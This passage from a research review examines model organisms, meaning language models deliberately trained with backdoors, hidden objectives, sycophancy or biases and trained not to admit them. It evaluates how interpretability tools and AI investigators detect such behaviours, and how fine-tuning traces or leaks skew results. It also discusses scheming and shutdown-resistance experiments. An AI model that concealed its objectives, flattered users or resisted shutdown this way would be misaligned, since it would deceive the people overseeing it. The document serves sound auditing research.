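|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Changes its behaviour when it sees a trigger | Rate of the behaviour with and without the trigger |
| Hidden objective | Tries to please the automated scorer used in training, and conceals this | Whether investigators who don't know the objective can identify it |
| Secret word | Gives clues about a word it keeps secret | Whether a method recovers the word |
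| Emergent misalignment | Misbehaves well beyond the task it was trained on | Share of responses that are misaligned, and share that are coherent |
| AuditBench | Shows one of 14 behaviours but rarely admits it | Whether any of an investigator's ten guesses is right |

Planting the behaviour does not reveal the mechanism in any of these cases. Researchers can check whether a method finds the secret word, but they have no independent description of how the model stores and conceals it. Emergent misalignment is a mixed case. Researchers deliberately train the narrow behaviour, but the broader misbehaviour develops without direct training, so it is closer to a natural behaviour than a secret word is.

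Three of the four human teams in Marks and colleagues' experiment found the hidden objective. Such an experiment depends on experts being available, and they can't take part again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator, which they could run many times. They also wanted a more varied set of models than the handful used in earlier experiments, since a tool that works on one planted behaviour may fail on another.

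Their 14 behaviours include flattery, inventing citations, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and opposing AI regulation. They trained each into Llama 3.3 70B using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to admit the behaviour when asked, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. They considered this step necessary because a model that readily admits its behaviour is a poor stand-in for one that conceals it.

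An AI judge first checked that each model showed its behaviour by rating responses to 50 scenarios from 0 to 10 and counting those that scored at least 5. The investigator then questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. This measure is generous because the investigator can make ten guesses and doesn't have to identify which is right.

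One of the 14 behaviours is deferring to users who are wrong, so researchers now study sycophancy in both natural and planted forms. The investigator identified the planted form in 17 of 64 runs, compared with 60 of 64 for a planted concern for animal welfare. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that Llama had quirks before they changed it. An investigator could report a real problem and still get no credit, because the answer key lists only the planted behaviours.

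Some planted behaviours are deliberately harmless. Szablewski and colleagues trained small models to believe false facts about baking cakes, to favour Italian food or to mention submarines in military contexts. Their main model was OLMo 2 1B, whose complete training data and procedure are public, so they could mix a behaviour into the original training as well as add it afterwards. This let them test whether the method of planting affects what interpretability tools find.

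*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) instead uses biases that a medical model might plausibly pick up from its training. One of its models favours a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, another recommends more aggressive treatment for young patients, and a third recommends lower doses for Asian patients. Each model is scored on medical questions that mention the relevant characteristic and on matching questions that don't. A model has learned the intended bias if it gives the biased answer to, say, 80% of the questions that mention the characteristic and 5% of those that don't. If it gives that answer to 80% of both, it has just learned to prefer the answer.

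### Published criteria and a warning

Sharkey and colleagues describe an ideal network as open, cheap, representative and replicable, with several random seeds and public training data. They expect that sharing such a network would let researchers check new results against old ones and build experimental tools on a reliable foundation.

The models now in use meet different requirements on this list. GPT-2 Small takes little compute to run and is open to inspection, but it can't do most of the tasks in *MIB*. Yang and colleagues and Szablewski and colleagues used OLMo because its training data is public. AuditBench's main model has 70 billion parameters and takes much more compute to run, though Sheshadri and colleagues also released versions based on the smaller Qwen 3 14B.

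For trained model organisms, Wang, Bau and Wallace propose three further criteria. The model should reliably show the planted behaviour, keep its general knowledge and conversational ability, and produce text and activations that don't give the behaviour away. They reviewed 11 earlier projects and found that all had measured the behaviour, but none had fully reported general conversational ability. They somewhat understate AuditBench's testing by crediting it only with measuring the behaviour, since Sheshadri and colleagues also report checking whether the models became worse at following instructions.

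Sharkey and colleagues warn that a poor choice of what to study can misdirect the whole field. Work on toy models, or on selected subtasks of larger ones, may favour methods that fail in realistic settings where safety is at stake. Their examples of such subtasks include refusal, as studied by Arditi and colleagues, so in their view the risk remains even when a behaviour is relevant to safety. They also worry that researchers could make many true statements about a model organism without learning anything of immediate practical use, and recommend pursuing engineering goals at the same time.

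## Do trained model organisms give misleading results?

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) found that training a model on one narrow subject changes its activations even on unrelated text. These changes often reveal what the researchers trained into the model. An interpretability tool that relies on them could do very well on trained model organisms and still miss a behaviour that developed in ordinary training.

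### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Minder and colleagues ran each organism, and the model it came from, on 10,000 ordinary web texts. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the result over all *N* texts:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{fine-tuned}}_{n,j} - h^{\text{original}}_{n,j}\right)$$

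Here *h* is the activation in the middle layer at token *j* of text *n*. They then used the model itself to translate this average difference into words. For a model trained to love cats, the top words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". They also added the difference to the model's activations while it answered unrelated requests. With the difference added, a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist produced text about a "cozy cat coffee".

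They tested 33 organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An AI investigator that had this evidence and could send the models five prompts identified the general subject of the training for 91% of them. Without the evidence, it did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts. It worked out most of the details for 30% of the organisms with the evidence and 1% without it.

The likely cause is overfitting. All the training examples share a subject, so a model can reduce its error by representing that subject on every input. To test this, Minder and colleagues replaced the part of each activation that lay along the average difference with the original model's value. This made the models worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents. The Qwen and Llama models got better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if they had overfit, while the result for Gemma was unclear.

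Broad training of the kind that produces chat assistants left little or no trace. The traces of narrow training were still readable when Minder and colleagues compared an organism with the base model from before its chat training, so these traces outweighed the effects of the much larger chat training stage. This difference between narrow and broad training is the strongest reason to doubt that success on narrowly trained organisms will carry over to ordinary models.

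Minder and colleagues weakened the traces by adding ordinary web text to 40,000 training documents. One web text for every ten documents made a clear difference, and with equal amounts the investigator's average score fell to 2 out of 5 or lower. But the models sometimes also learned the planted facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B. Some of the drop may therefore reflect a weaker behaviour rather than a more realistic one.

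### One quirk, many ways to plant it

Szablewski and colleagues removed this ambiguity by comparing models that show the same quirk about equally often but learned it in different ways. Six of their seven training methods added the quirk to a finished chat model, using documents that describe it, example conversations, or pairs of responses in which the preferred one shows the quirk. Each kind of data was used either alone or mixed equally with unrelated data. The seventh method, integrated training, put the quirk into the preference data that developers originally used to train OLMo 2 1B. Fewer than 2.5% of those 378,301 examples carried the quirk, so this method is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might enter a company's own training.

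Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 organisms. Of these, 42 cover every combination of three quirks, seven methods and two base models (OLMo and Gemma 3 1B). Another 14 repeat the cake-baking quirk with the training data in a different order, and 5 use a different source of data for the submarine quirk. They also trained 96 "students", each of which learned a quirk only from the responses of a "teacher" from the other model family that already showed it.

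They adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the rates matched. The table shows how often the OLMo models showed the quirk in their responses to 435 relevant prompts.

| Quirk | Before training | After training, range across methods |
|---|---|---|
| False facts about baking cakes | 3% | 23–31% |
| Preference for Italian food | 3% | 9–15% |
| Mentioning submarines in military contexts | 21% | 75–81% |

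Szablewski and colleagues excluded the submarine models trained on documents, because an investigator could often guess the quirk from their ordinary answers. They tested the rest with four tools:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- Activation steering adds the average difference between organism and original to the organism's activations, as Minder and colleagues did, and an investigator compares the resulting text with normal output.
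- The logit lens uses the model's output layer to turn an activation from an earlier layer into word probabilities.
- The Jacobian lens does the same, but corrects for the changes that later layers would make.

Sparse autoencoders gave so little signal that the main results leave them out.

How well a tool worked depended heavily on the training method. The table gives the average accuracy of activation oracles.

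| Models | Quirk correctly identified |
|---|---|
| All directly trained organisms | 41.1% |
| Integrated training only | 10.8% |
| Students of teachers trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Students of teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of teachers trained on preference pairs afterwards | 6.0% |
| Students of teachers with integrated training | 4.8% |

Integrated training gave the lowest or second-lowest scores for activation oracles and steering with essentially every quirk and both base models. The ranking of the other methods varied by quirk, by tool and sometimes between OLMo and Gemma. Submarine models trained on fully synthetic examples were harder to interpret than those trained on rewritten real ones. Shuffling the training data made little difference, but Szablewski and colleagues tested this only on the cake quirk, which was hard to interpret anyway.

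Mixing in unrelated data no longer had a consistent effect. Across eight comparisons with activation oracles, it lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Minder and colleagues had kept the amount of quirk data fixed, while Szablewski and colleagues matched how strongly the mixed and unmixed models showed the quirk, which often required more quirk data for the mixed model. For the cake quirk, the mixed model trained on preference pairs used about 6,750 quirk examples, compared with 2,688 for the unmixed one. The two studies also used different tools, but their results suggest that dilution makes a quirk harder to detect partly by weakening it.

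Most of the good scores also required access to the original model for comparison. Developers of a new frontier model often have no version that differs only in the behaviour in question.

The quirks were harmless and the models small, so the exact figures may not apply to a large model that hides a dangerous aim. The variation in results between training methods is still a serious problem for existing benchmarks, because a tool's score on a single organism depends partly on the training method, which the organism's developers may have chosen for convenience.

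### What should an organism preserve?

Wang, Bau and Wallace turned their criteria for a good organism into measures that compare it with its original model:

| Criterion | Measure | Ideal result |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | How often it appears with the trigger and without it | Often with, rarely without |
| Knowledge | Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test | Same as the original |
| Conversation | Score on MT-Bench, where an AI judge rates chat responses | Same as the original |
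| Natural reasoning | How often a judge can tell its written reasoning from the original's | 50%, no better than guessing |
| Natural activations | Share of words decoded from activation differences that relate to the behaviour | 0% |

They convert every measure except the behaviour rates to a scale on which 1 means indistinguishable from the original. For written reasoning, the score is 2(1 − *d*), capped at 1, where *d* is the judge's accuracy. If the judge is right 77% of the time, the organism scores 0.46.

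They applied these checks to 80 organisms from an existing collection called Pando. Each is a version of Gemma 2 2B that follows a hidden rule when it recommends whether to buy a car, for instance "yes if the car is from 2010 or earlier". The original developers had trained the models to answer only "yes" or "no". Wang, Bau and Wallace retrained all 80 on the same rules with preference pairs and required each to follow its rule at least 95% of the time. Average chat quality rose from 85.7% of the original Gemma's to about 94%, and the score for natural reasoning rose from 0.47 to about 0.88. The first training method had therefore done considerable damage that a test of the rules alone would have missed.

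Wang, Bau and Wallace tested whether the healthier models also gave different results with interpretability tools. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, along with a tool's output, and guessed the rule. A second agent used that guess to predict 90 further decisions. The researchers then compared how much each model had improved on their measures with how much the accuracy of those predictions had changed.

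Improvements on the four measures predicted success fairly well for the logit lens but hardly at all for most other methods. For the logit lens, they explained 25% of the variation, beyond what the complexity of the rule explained, and larger gains on MMLU and MT-Bench went with larger gains in finding the rule. Of the eight other methods, two of them simple baselines, only circuit tracing showed a relationship that survived correction for multiple tests, and that result depended on a few individual models.

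### Repairing an organism

To reduce the damage, Wang, Bau and Wallace merge the trained model with its original by averaging their weights:

$$W_{\text{merged}} = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{trained}}, \qquad 0 \le q \le 1$$

If training changed a weight from 2.0 to 3.0, a *q* of 0.8 gives 2.8. They tried this on medical models based on Llama 3.1 8B. In a model that recommends more aggressive treatment for young patients, the bias appeared as often at *q* = 0.8 as before merging, and fell below their threshold only when *q* was 0.6 or less. Moving the weights towards the original also restored much of the model's lost medical accuracy.

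On average, though, merging added little to the improvement from a better training method. The table gives the mean of the scores, including one for medical accuracy, for models that had learned the bias.

| Planted bias | Example answers | Preference pairs | Preference pairs, then merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.921 | 0.958 | 0.970 |
| Race | 0.952 | 0.982 | 0.987 |
| Gender | 0.937 | 0.980 | 0.983 |

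For race and gender, the margins of error in the last two columns overlap.

Wang, Bau and Wallace advise against routinely mixing in chat data, whereas Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible. In all six medical comparisons, chat data made the models reason less naturally, because they picked up the style of the added text. With one dataset, 11.1% of their solutions to maths problems contained bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% for the original model.

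The two recommendations address different problems. The medical models learned only to choose an answer, and their activations barely revealed the bias even without mixing. Training on documents is more likely to leave traces. When Wang, Bau and Wallace checked some of Szablewski and colleagues' models, those trained on documents about cakes scored only 0.75 to 0.78 for natural activations. Mixing makes sense for such a model, as long as the added data doesn't introduce a new oddity.

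It may help to let the model write the added data itself. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on responses written by Claude, which lowered its accuracy on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Mixing in Qwen's own answers to unrelated requests recovered most of the lost accuracy and kept the trained behaviour. Mixing in another Claude model's answers to the same requests did not recover the accuracy. Adding Qwen's answers after the main training restored accuracy but eroded the behaviour. De la Fuente and Conmy measured accuracy rather than style, so whether a model's own answers would also prevent the stray bulleted lists is still untested.

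### Are realistic organisms easier or harder to read?

Szablewski and colleagues found that their most realistic training method usually made quirks harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace reanalysed 19 organisms from the same collection and found that the logit lens worked better on models that stayed closer to their originals. Its success correlated with MMLU (0.76), MT-Bench (0.61) and natural reasoning (0.58). If staying close to the original makes an organism realistic, the two findings seem to conflict.

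Much of the conflict comes from what the two teams measured. Szablewski and colleagues judge realism by how a model acquired its quirk, while Wang, Bau and Wallace examine the finished model. A model can chat normally even if its developer added the quirk in a very artificial way. The teams' evidence also comes from different tools. The low scores for integrated training came from activation oracles and steering. With the logit lens, the integrated model that preferred Italian food was an exception to the pattern.

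The studies also used the logit lens differently. Szablewski and colleagues applied it to the difference between two models, which should be easiest to read when training has pushed the activations strongly in one direction. In the Pando tests, the agent saw readings of a single model's activations, which may be clearer when the model still works normally. Less disruptive training could therefore make the first kind of reading harder and the second easier. This can't explain every result, because the reanalysis of the 19 models reran the collection's own tests.

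The small sample is another reason for caution. With 19 models, a correlation of 0.58 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.8. The models also cover three quirks, some easier to read than others, and that difference could create or hide a correlation. The teams may also have measured the quirks differently. Wang, Bau and Wallace give a rate of 71% for two of the cake models, while Szablewski and colleagues reported 23% to 31%.

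The best evidence against a general rule comes from Wang, Bau and Wallace's own 163 medical models. They counted how many of the words that the Jacobian lens produced were related to the planted bias, and correlated this with the models' abilities:

| Planted bias | Correlation with chat quality | Correlation with medical accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Race | +0.29 | +0.49 |
| Gender | −0.40 | +0.01 |
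| Age | −0.49 | −0.33 |

Better models revealed more about the race bias and less about the age bias. When an AI investigator used the tools to look for the bias, only 1 of the 60 correlations between its score and the models' measures remained significant after correction, and that one was negative. Its success depended much more on whether the models disclosed the bias in their answers. In their biased answers, the models mentioned race as a reason 79% of the time, gender 44% and age 9%. How often a model did this had a correlation of 0.79 with the investigator's success from conversation alone.

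The different measures and the small sample are together enough to explain the apparent conflict. Neither study shows that realism itself makes a model easier or harder to interpret.

A low score also doesn't show that an organism is realistic. Szablewski and colleagues recommend students as cheap, difficult tests, and suggest that they are hard to read because they learn from a teacher's ordinary responses instead of from oddly written training data. But students learn from a different model's outputs, the kind of training that lowered GPQA accuracy in de la Fuente and Conmy's experiments. Szablewski and colleagues checked that the students wrote coherent text, but this check would catch only severe damage. Some students may be hard to read because they are damaged, and measuring their knowledge and chat quality would help settle this.

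### Leaks, and how serious they are

An informal research note, Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026), reports damage in three other groups of organisms, including AuditBench. Most of the organisms had less consistent preferences than their original models, and many followed instructions less well. Most still did well on MMLU, so a developer who ran only that test would have missed the problem.

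Some AuditBench models also repeated their training material without being asked. Their training documents describe a fictional AI system called PRISM-4. When Arcadia Alignment asked the flattery model what had inspired an author to write a book, it credited PRISM-4 and its habit of offering personalised praise. Among 18,584 responses from versions based on Qwen 3 14B, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional maker. In a sample of these, 41% had no connection to the prompt, and about half of those also described the planted behaviour. By these figures, roughly 3% of all responses revealed the planted behaviour when nothing in the prompt called for it.

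Commenters on the note dispute how much this matters. One of AuditBench's developers replied that they had trained the Qwen models without written reasoning, which probably explains why these models' reasoning often broke down. The developer added that their main results came from Llama. This doesn't explain the leaks, but the 15.2% figure is also for Qwen and may not apply to Llama. Another commenter thought most of the evidence of damage was weak, because a model trained to be poetic or flattering should be expected to follow precise instructions less well, but agreed that conspicuous quirks are a problem when testing auditing tools.

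A third commenter reported similar leaks in many public organisms outside AuditBench. That commenter's team has a model complete many texts, then ranks the completions by how much more probable they are under the organism than under a trusted reference model. With this method, an investigator detected 73% of AuditBench's behaviours on average. The method relies on a leak that a naturally deceptive model might not have, so its success is weak evidence that it would expose such a model.

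### The case for planting behaviours

Researchers found these problems because they knew what they had planted. When an activation oracle missed the preference for Italian food, Szablewski and colleagues could count that as a failure. If the same tool found nothing unusual in an ordinary chat model, nobody would know whether it had failed.

Some purposes also don't require a realistic organism. *Three types of model organism* (Ward, 2026) distinguishes natural organisms, which show how a failure could arise in plausible training, from worst-case organisms, which researchers use to test safety methods. A worst-case organism only needs to be harder to deal with than the real problem. If a method finds a secret researchers hid as well as they could, it should also find one that is less well hidden. Ward puts AuditBench in the worst-case group.

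The traces and leaks undermine that argument because they make the planted behaviour easier to find than it should be. A tool's success on a leaky organism is therefore weak evidence that it will work elsewhere. Its failure is more informative, as long as the organism is otherwise healthy. A commenter on Ward's post objected that merely hoping an organism is harder than the real case is bad security practice. The commenter added that organisms can show that a failure is possible but never that it is absent. Ward answered that researchers need good reasons to believe the organism is harder. Matched quirk rates, tests for leaks and checks of general ability could provide some of these.

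*On model organisms* (2026) compares planted behaviours to the diseases that biologists induce in mice. A mouse may develop liver cancer that resembles the human disease, but it is usually young and otherwise healthy, while human patients are often old and have weak immune systems. The essay suggests that the AuditBench models are similarly unrepresentative of a model that became deceptive by itself. It proposes reserving "model organism" for models from realistic training, such as Google's Gemma, and calling the others "trait models" or "pathology models". It also notes that researchers who suspect a company's training process of causing a problem can rebuild something like that process and see what happens, whereas biologists can't create a new species. Szablewski and colleagues' integrated training is a small step in this direction, since it reproduces one stage of a real model's training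 with altered data.

In Ward's third type, the constructed organism, researchers directly train a model to have the property they want to study, such as scheming, to learn how a real system with that property might behave. Ward recommends building such organisms through several independent training processes, because a result that appears in all of them is more likely to hold for the real system. Interpretability tools could be tested the same way, and the 61 organisms and their students make this possible for three simple quirks. So far, none of the four tools has passed, because their success has varied too much between training methods.

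## Which lessons transfer to choosing behaviours for alignment research, and which do not?

Conclusions in grammar research, as in work on trained model organisms, often depended on how researchers made the materials, chose the model or scored the answers. This suggests seven lessons for choosing which behaviours to study. Most are already published advice, and the rest are inferences from the grammar results.

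| Lesson | Evidence from grammar | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a behaviour for which a cheap rule and the real ability give different answers | Attractors separate agreement with the subject from agreement with the nearest noun | Published as advice on test design; an inference as a reason to choose a behaviour |
| Run simple baselines first | A list of nouns predicts about 95% of agreement in Wikipedia | Published |
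| Vary how the materials or organisms are made | A capital letter moved agreement accuracy by up to 19 points | Published separately for prompts and for organisms; the parallel is an inference |
| Fix the definition before testing | One model passed 5% or 66% of parasitic-gap items, depending on the criterion | Published |
| Study a family of related behaviours | In 2019, success on agreement did not extend to NPIs or islands | Published |
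| Do not generalise from one small model | The 2016 conclusion about language models lasted less than two years | Published for grammar; an inference for alignment |
| Require several methods to agree | Five methods gave different pictures of what BERT knew about NPIs | Published |

### Cheap rules and baselines

Sycophancy is a promising behaviour to study because several simple rules can produce the same answers, and researchers can write questions on which those rules give different answers. Many tests don't include such questions. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) uses 900 questions in which a user states an opinion, and counts every answer that matches the opinion as sycophantic. The political questions come from 159 liberal and 141 conservative users, so a model that always gave the liberal answer would count as sycophantic on 53% of those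 questions. Scores on this test are only meaningful relative to a baseline of about 50%.

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, solved this problem by having the user state each side of a question in separate conversations. Llama-3-8B-Instruct agreed 90% of the time when the user said books are better than films, and disagreed about as often when the user preferred films, so it had a stable preference for books. Testing only the first side would have made it look sycophantic. However, it agreed with both sides on 7 of 25 topics, including cats versus dogs and tea versus coffee.

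Baselines matter just as much for work on a model's internals. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that many early probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. A baseline is harder to find for a behaviour such as cheating, because nobody knows how often an honest but fallible model would appear to cheat.

### A worked example: testing sycophancy

The following design combines features of several published tests. All the numbers are invented.

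A researcher asks a model "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Rhine?" and, in a separate conversation, "Which river is shorter?" The Danube is longer, so the correct answer changes while the two options stay the same. The user adds either "I think it's the Danube" or "I think it's the Rhine". These four versions cross the user's stated view with the truth. The researcher repeats this with 200 pairs of rivers, cities and so on, and records how often the model chooses the option in the Danube's place:

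| Question and correct answer | User suggests the Danube | User suggests the Rhine |
|---|---|---|
| Which is longer? (Danube) | 98% | 60% |
| Which is shorter? (Rhine) | 40% | 2% |

A model that always agreed with the user would score 100% in the left column and 0% in the right one. A model that knew the answers and ignored the user would score 100% in the top row and 0% in the bottom one. To measure the two influences, the researcher averages the differences between columns and between rows:

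$$\text{user's view} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(98-60)+(40-2)\right] = 38 \text{ points}$$

$$\text{truth} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(98-40)+(60-2)\right] = 58 \text{ points}$$

An ordinary sycophancy test would include only the two cells in which the user is wrong, and would show that the model gives in 40% of the time. The other two cells, in which the user is right, matter when someone tries to fix the problem. If further training reduced agreement with mistaken users from 40% to 10%, but also reduced agreement with correct users from 98% to 70%, the model would have partly learned to contradict people. Buchan found a milder version of this side effect after steering Llama's activations away from agreement. Agreement fell by 89% on the sycophantic topics, but also by 14% on true statements such as that the Earth is round.

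The 38 points may also have little to do with the user. The user's opinion is the latest claim in the prompt, so a model that repeated the latest claim would produce the same pattern. To separate these explanations, the researcher adds a neighbour who disagrees with the user, and varies who speaks last. One version ends "My neighbour thinks it's the Danube. I think it's the Rhine", and another has the two sentences in the opposite order. Each speaker is right half of the time. The table shows how often the answer matches the user's:

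| Rule or model | User's view comes last | Neighbour's view comes last |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore both and answer correctly | 50% | 50% |
| Agree with the user | 100% | 100% |
| Repeat the latest claim | 100% | 0% |
| Invented model | 68% | 36% |

The invented model sides with the user 52% of the time on average, 2 points more than if it treated the speakers equally. A claim gains 16 points when it comes last. Most of this model's apparent sycophancy is therefore a tendency to repeat recent claims, so training against deference to users could miss the cause.

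*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) uses similar controls for personal disputes. It presents each dispute in four versions, varying which person is "me" and whose story comes first.

### Who makes the claim?

Real models do take account of who is speaking. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested two versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on multiple-choice questions that the models had answered correctly. They added a claim supporting a plausible wrong answer and varied its source. The models adopted the claim more often from the user than from a neutral third party, so they were not just repeating what they had read. But they adopted it far more often from a credible source, such as an expert or a reference work. When the user and a credible source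 supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer more often chose the credible source's answer.

In some prompts, Shapira and colleagues also told the models that only an independent grader would see the answer. This made little difference, which counts against the idea that the models were trying to please the user. But all of these prompts also stated that the score depended only on factual correctness, which may have discouraged flattery regardless of who would see the answer.

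They conclude that factual sycophancy is a failure of in-context updating, the generally useful process of revising an answer in response to new information. A low sycophancy score can therefore also reflect a model that updates too little. In one comparison, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time, but half of these suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong. When a credible source made the suggestions, Opus adopted only 27% of them and Sonnet adopted 98%.

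In two smaller open models, Shapira and colleagues found 1,000 weights, out of billions, whose removal reduced sycophancy. Removing them also made the models less responsive to credible sources, even when the source was right, but hardly affected their general abilities. A separate search that used only claims from credible sources found about a third of the same weights. When the researchers repeated the original search with different examples, they found 70% to 85% of the same weights. The overlap between the two behaviours is therefore a little under half of what we would expect if they used identical weights.

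### Prompts can create a result

SycEval is a benchmark in which a user objects to a model's answer. The SycEval paper reports that, on maths problems, models gave in more often when the user objected before the model had answered (61.75%) than afterwards (56.52%), and attributes the difference to timing. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) identifies an artefact in this comparison. At the two weakest of four levels of pressure, the user names an answer in the early objection but only tells the model it is wrong in the late one.

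They therefore wrote a late objection that also names an answer. The table shows percentage-point changes in how often the model's answer matched the one the user supported.

| Model and task | Naming an answer | Objecting early instead of late, with an answer named both times |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +45.7 | −14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | +48.9 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +14.1 | +20.2 |
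| Llama-3.1-8B, free-form answers | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, free-form answers | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) |

Naming an answer had a large effect in all five cases, and the effect of timing reversed in three. These results show that SycEval's original prompts could not isolate timing. SycEval's conclusion may still hold for the models it tested, since they were larger proprietary models and it combined all four levels of pressure.

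Gupta and colleagues moved an instruction about answer format from the objection to the original question. On the same 36 questions, the rate of giving in to the objection rose by 19 points for Qwen2.5-3B and fell by 8 points for Qwen3-4B. The two instructions were worded slightly differently, so position may not be the only cause. Even so, a researcher who tested only one of these models could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

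SycEval's early and late objections were meant to work like a minimal pair, but they differed in two respects. Researchers who notice the extra difference can correct this kind of mistake by adding a condition that changes only one of them. Trained model organisms need similar controls, because a tool's success can depend on the training method.

### One definition or several?

Researchers define sycophancy in other ways besides those in SycEval, Perez and ELEPHANT. According to *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), some have measured whether a model supports the user's side in personal conflicts, and whether it fails to question how the user frames a request for advice.

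Even agreement with false claims needs a careful definition. *BASIL* (2025) warns that a prompt designed to induce sycophancy may contain real evidence, so a model that changes its answer may be updating rationally. Counting only changes from right to wrong answers does not fully solve this problem, because credible evidence sometimes points to the wrong answer. Shapira and colleagues therefore judge a change by the evidence the model had at the time.

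Fixing a definition in advance stops researchers from choosing the one that makes their result look best, but the definition may still cover more than one phenomenon. In Buchan's test, Llama agreed with both sides of a question about the ethics of zoos, 73% and 87% of the time, which counted as sycophancy under the study's definition. But steering reduced its agreement by only 24%, while the pattern on other topics predicted a 72% reduction.

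The differences between forms of sycophancy are another reason to study several of them. *PARROT* (2025) reports that the parts of another benchmark, Syco-bench, which include taking the user's side, mirroring the user's views and accepting delusions, correlate only weakly (below 0.3). Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that the weights behind factual sycophancy also support excessive praise of a user's work or validation of the user's moral views.

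Graichen and colleagues found that models that did well on one BLiMP phenomenon tended to do well on the others. A researcher could therefore use agreement to rank models' grammar roughly, but could not assume that their scores would be as high on other phenomena. The median score was above 85% for every kind of agreement and below 75% for NPIs and islands. Judging by Syco-bench, a single test of sycophancy may not even rank models reliably. Studying a whole family of behaviours takes more work, though, and may leave less time to examine any one of them closely.

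### Which models and which methods?

Large models are difficult to analyse internally. Shapira and colleagues tested frontier models by examining their answers, but searched for mechanisms in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters because that work required access to the weights. The two parts of their study support each other, but they do not show that Opus 5 uses the mechanism found in Llama.

Smaller models don't always behave alike either. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) estimates how much each word contributes to a model's answer when the prompt includes a false claim from an authority. In four of five models, the claim, rather than the authority's biography, had a larger share of the influence when the model accepted the claim than when it didn't. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed no such difference.

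Differences in method can also look like disagreements about facts. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* separated agreement with false claims from agreement with true ones, whereas Buchan's steering changed both. Both studies steered with differences between average activations, but Buchan subtracted the average for all agreement from the average for all disagreement, whether the statements were true or false. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* calculated a separate direction for each kind of agreement.

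They also intervened at different depths. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* found almost the same direction for both kinds of agreement (a cosine similarity of about 0.99). By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. Buchan steered at layer 8 of a different model, and steering at layer 24 had almost no effect. The two results are compatible if a general agreement signal in the early layers splits into more specific signals in later ones, although nobody has tested this in a single model.

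In Graichen and colleagues' review, 85% of studies that used probes recovered information about sentence structure. This rate was similar across phenomena, even though models were clearly more accurate on some than on others, so successful probing was a poor guide to how well a model handled a phenomenon. Graichen and colleagues recommend combining observation with intervention because no single method is sufficient.

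Agreement between methods is most informative when they don't share weaknesses. For example, Shapira and colleagues' two results about shared weights both rely on the same procedure for selecting weights, so a flaw in that procedure could affect both.

### Where the comparison with grammar breaks down

Researchers studying grammatical agreement had a clear standard of correctness and decades of data on people's errors. Researchers are only now building a comparable standard for sycophancy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) describes four studies used to develop a measure that both people and automated raters can apply. Its three components include excitement and obsequiousness, and people tended to see excitement as positive but not obsequiousness. People therefore do not always see a higher score on this scale as worse.

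Agreement also depends on one word at a known point in the sentence, so researchers can measure a slight preference directly. For behaviour in conversation, they often have to collect many answers. Gupta and colleagues took 20 per question, because a model that gives in 20% of the time would appear never to give in if they looked only at its most likely answer. Deception can extend over a long conversation or a task with hundreds of steps, so there may be no single word at which to compare an honest model with a deceptive one. Many interpretability methods need such a point.

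Researchers also disagree about what would count as evidence of deception. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2025) compares research on scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers often relied on striking anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded and counted the signs of a chimpanzee named Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting him without realising it.

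Summerfield and colleagues argue that studies of scheming similarly rely too much on anecdotes, often lack control conditions, have unclear theories and describe their results in exaggerated terms. For example, researchers have told a model to solve as many problems as possible and then to shut itself down. If the model keeps working, it may look like it is trying to survive. Summerfield and colleagues suggest also giving the model an equally contradictory but harmless task, such as recommending one dessert after learning that another is better. Like a minimal pair in grammar, this control keeps the contradiction but removes the shutdown. If the model is inconsistent just as often about desserts, the shutdown result is weak evidence of a wish to survive.

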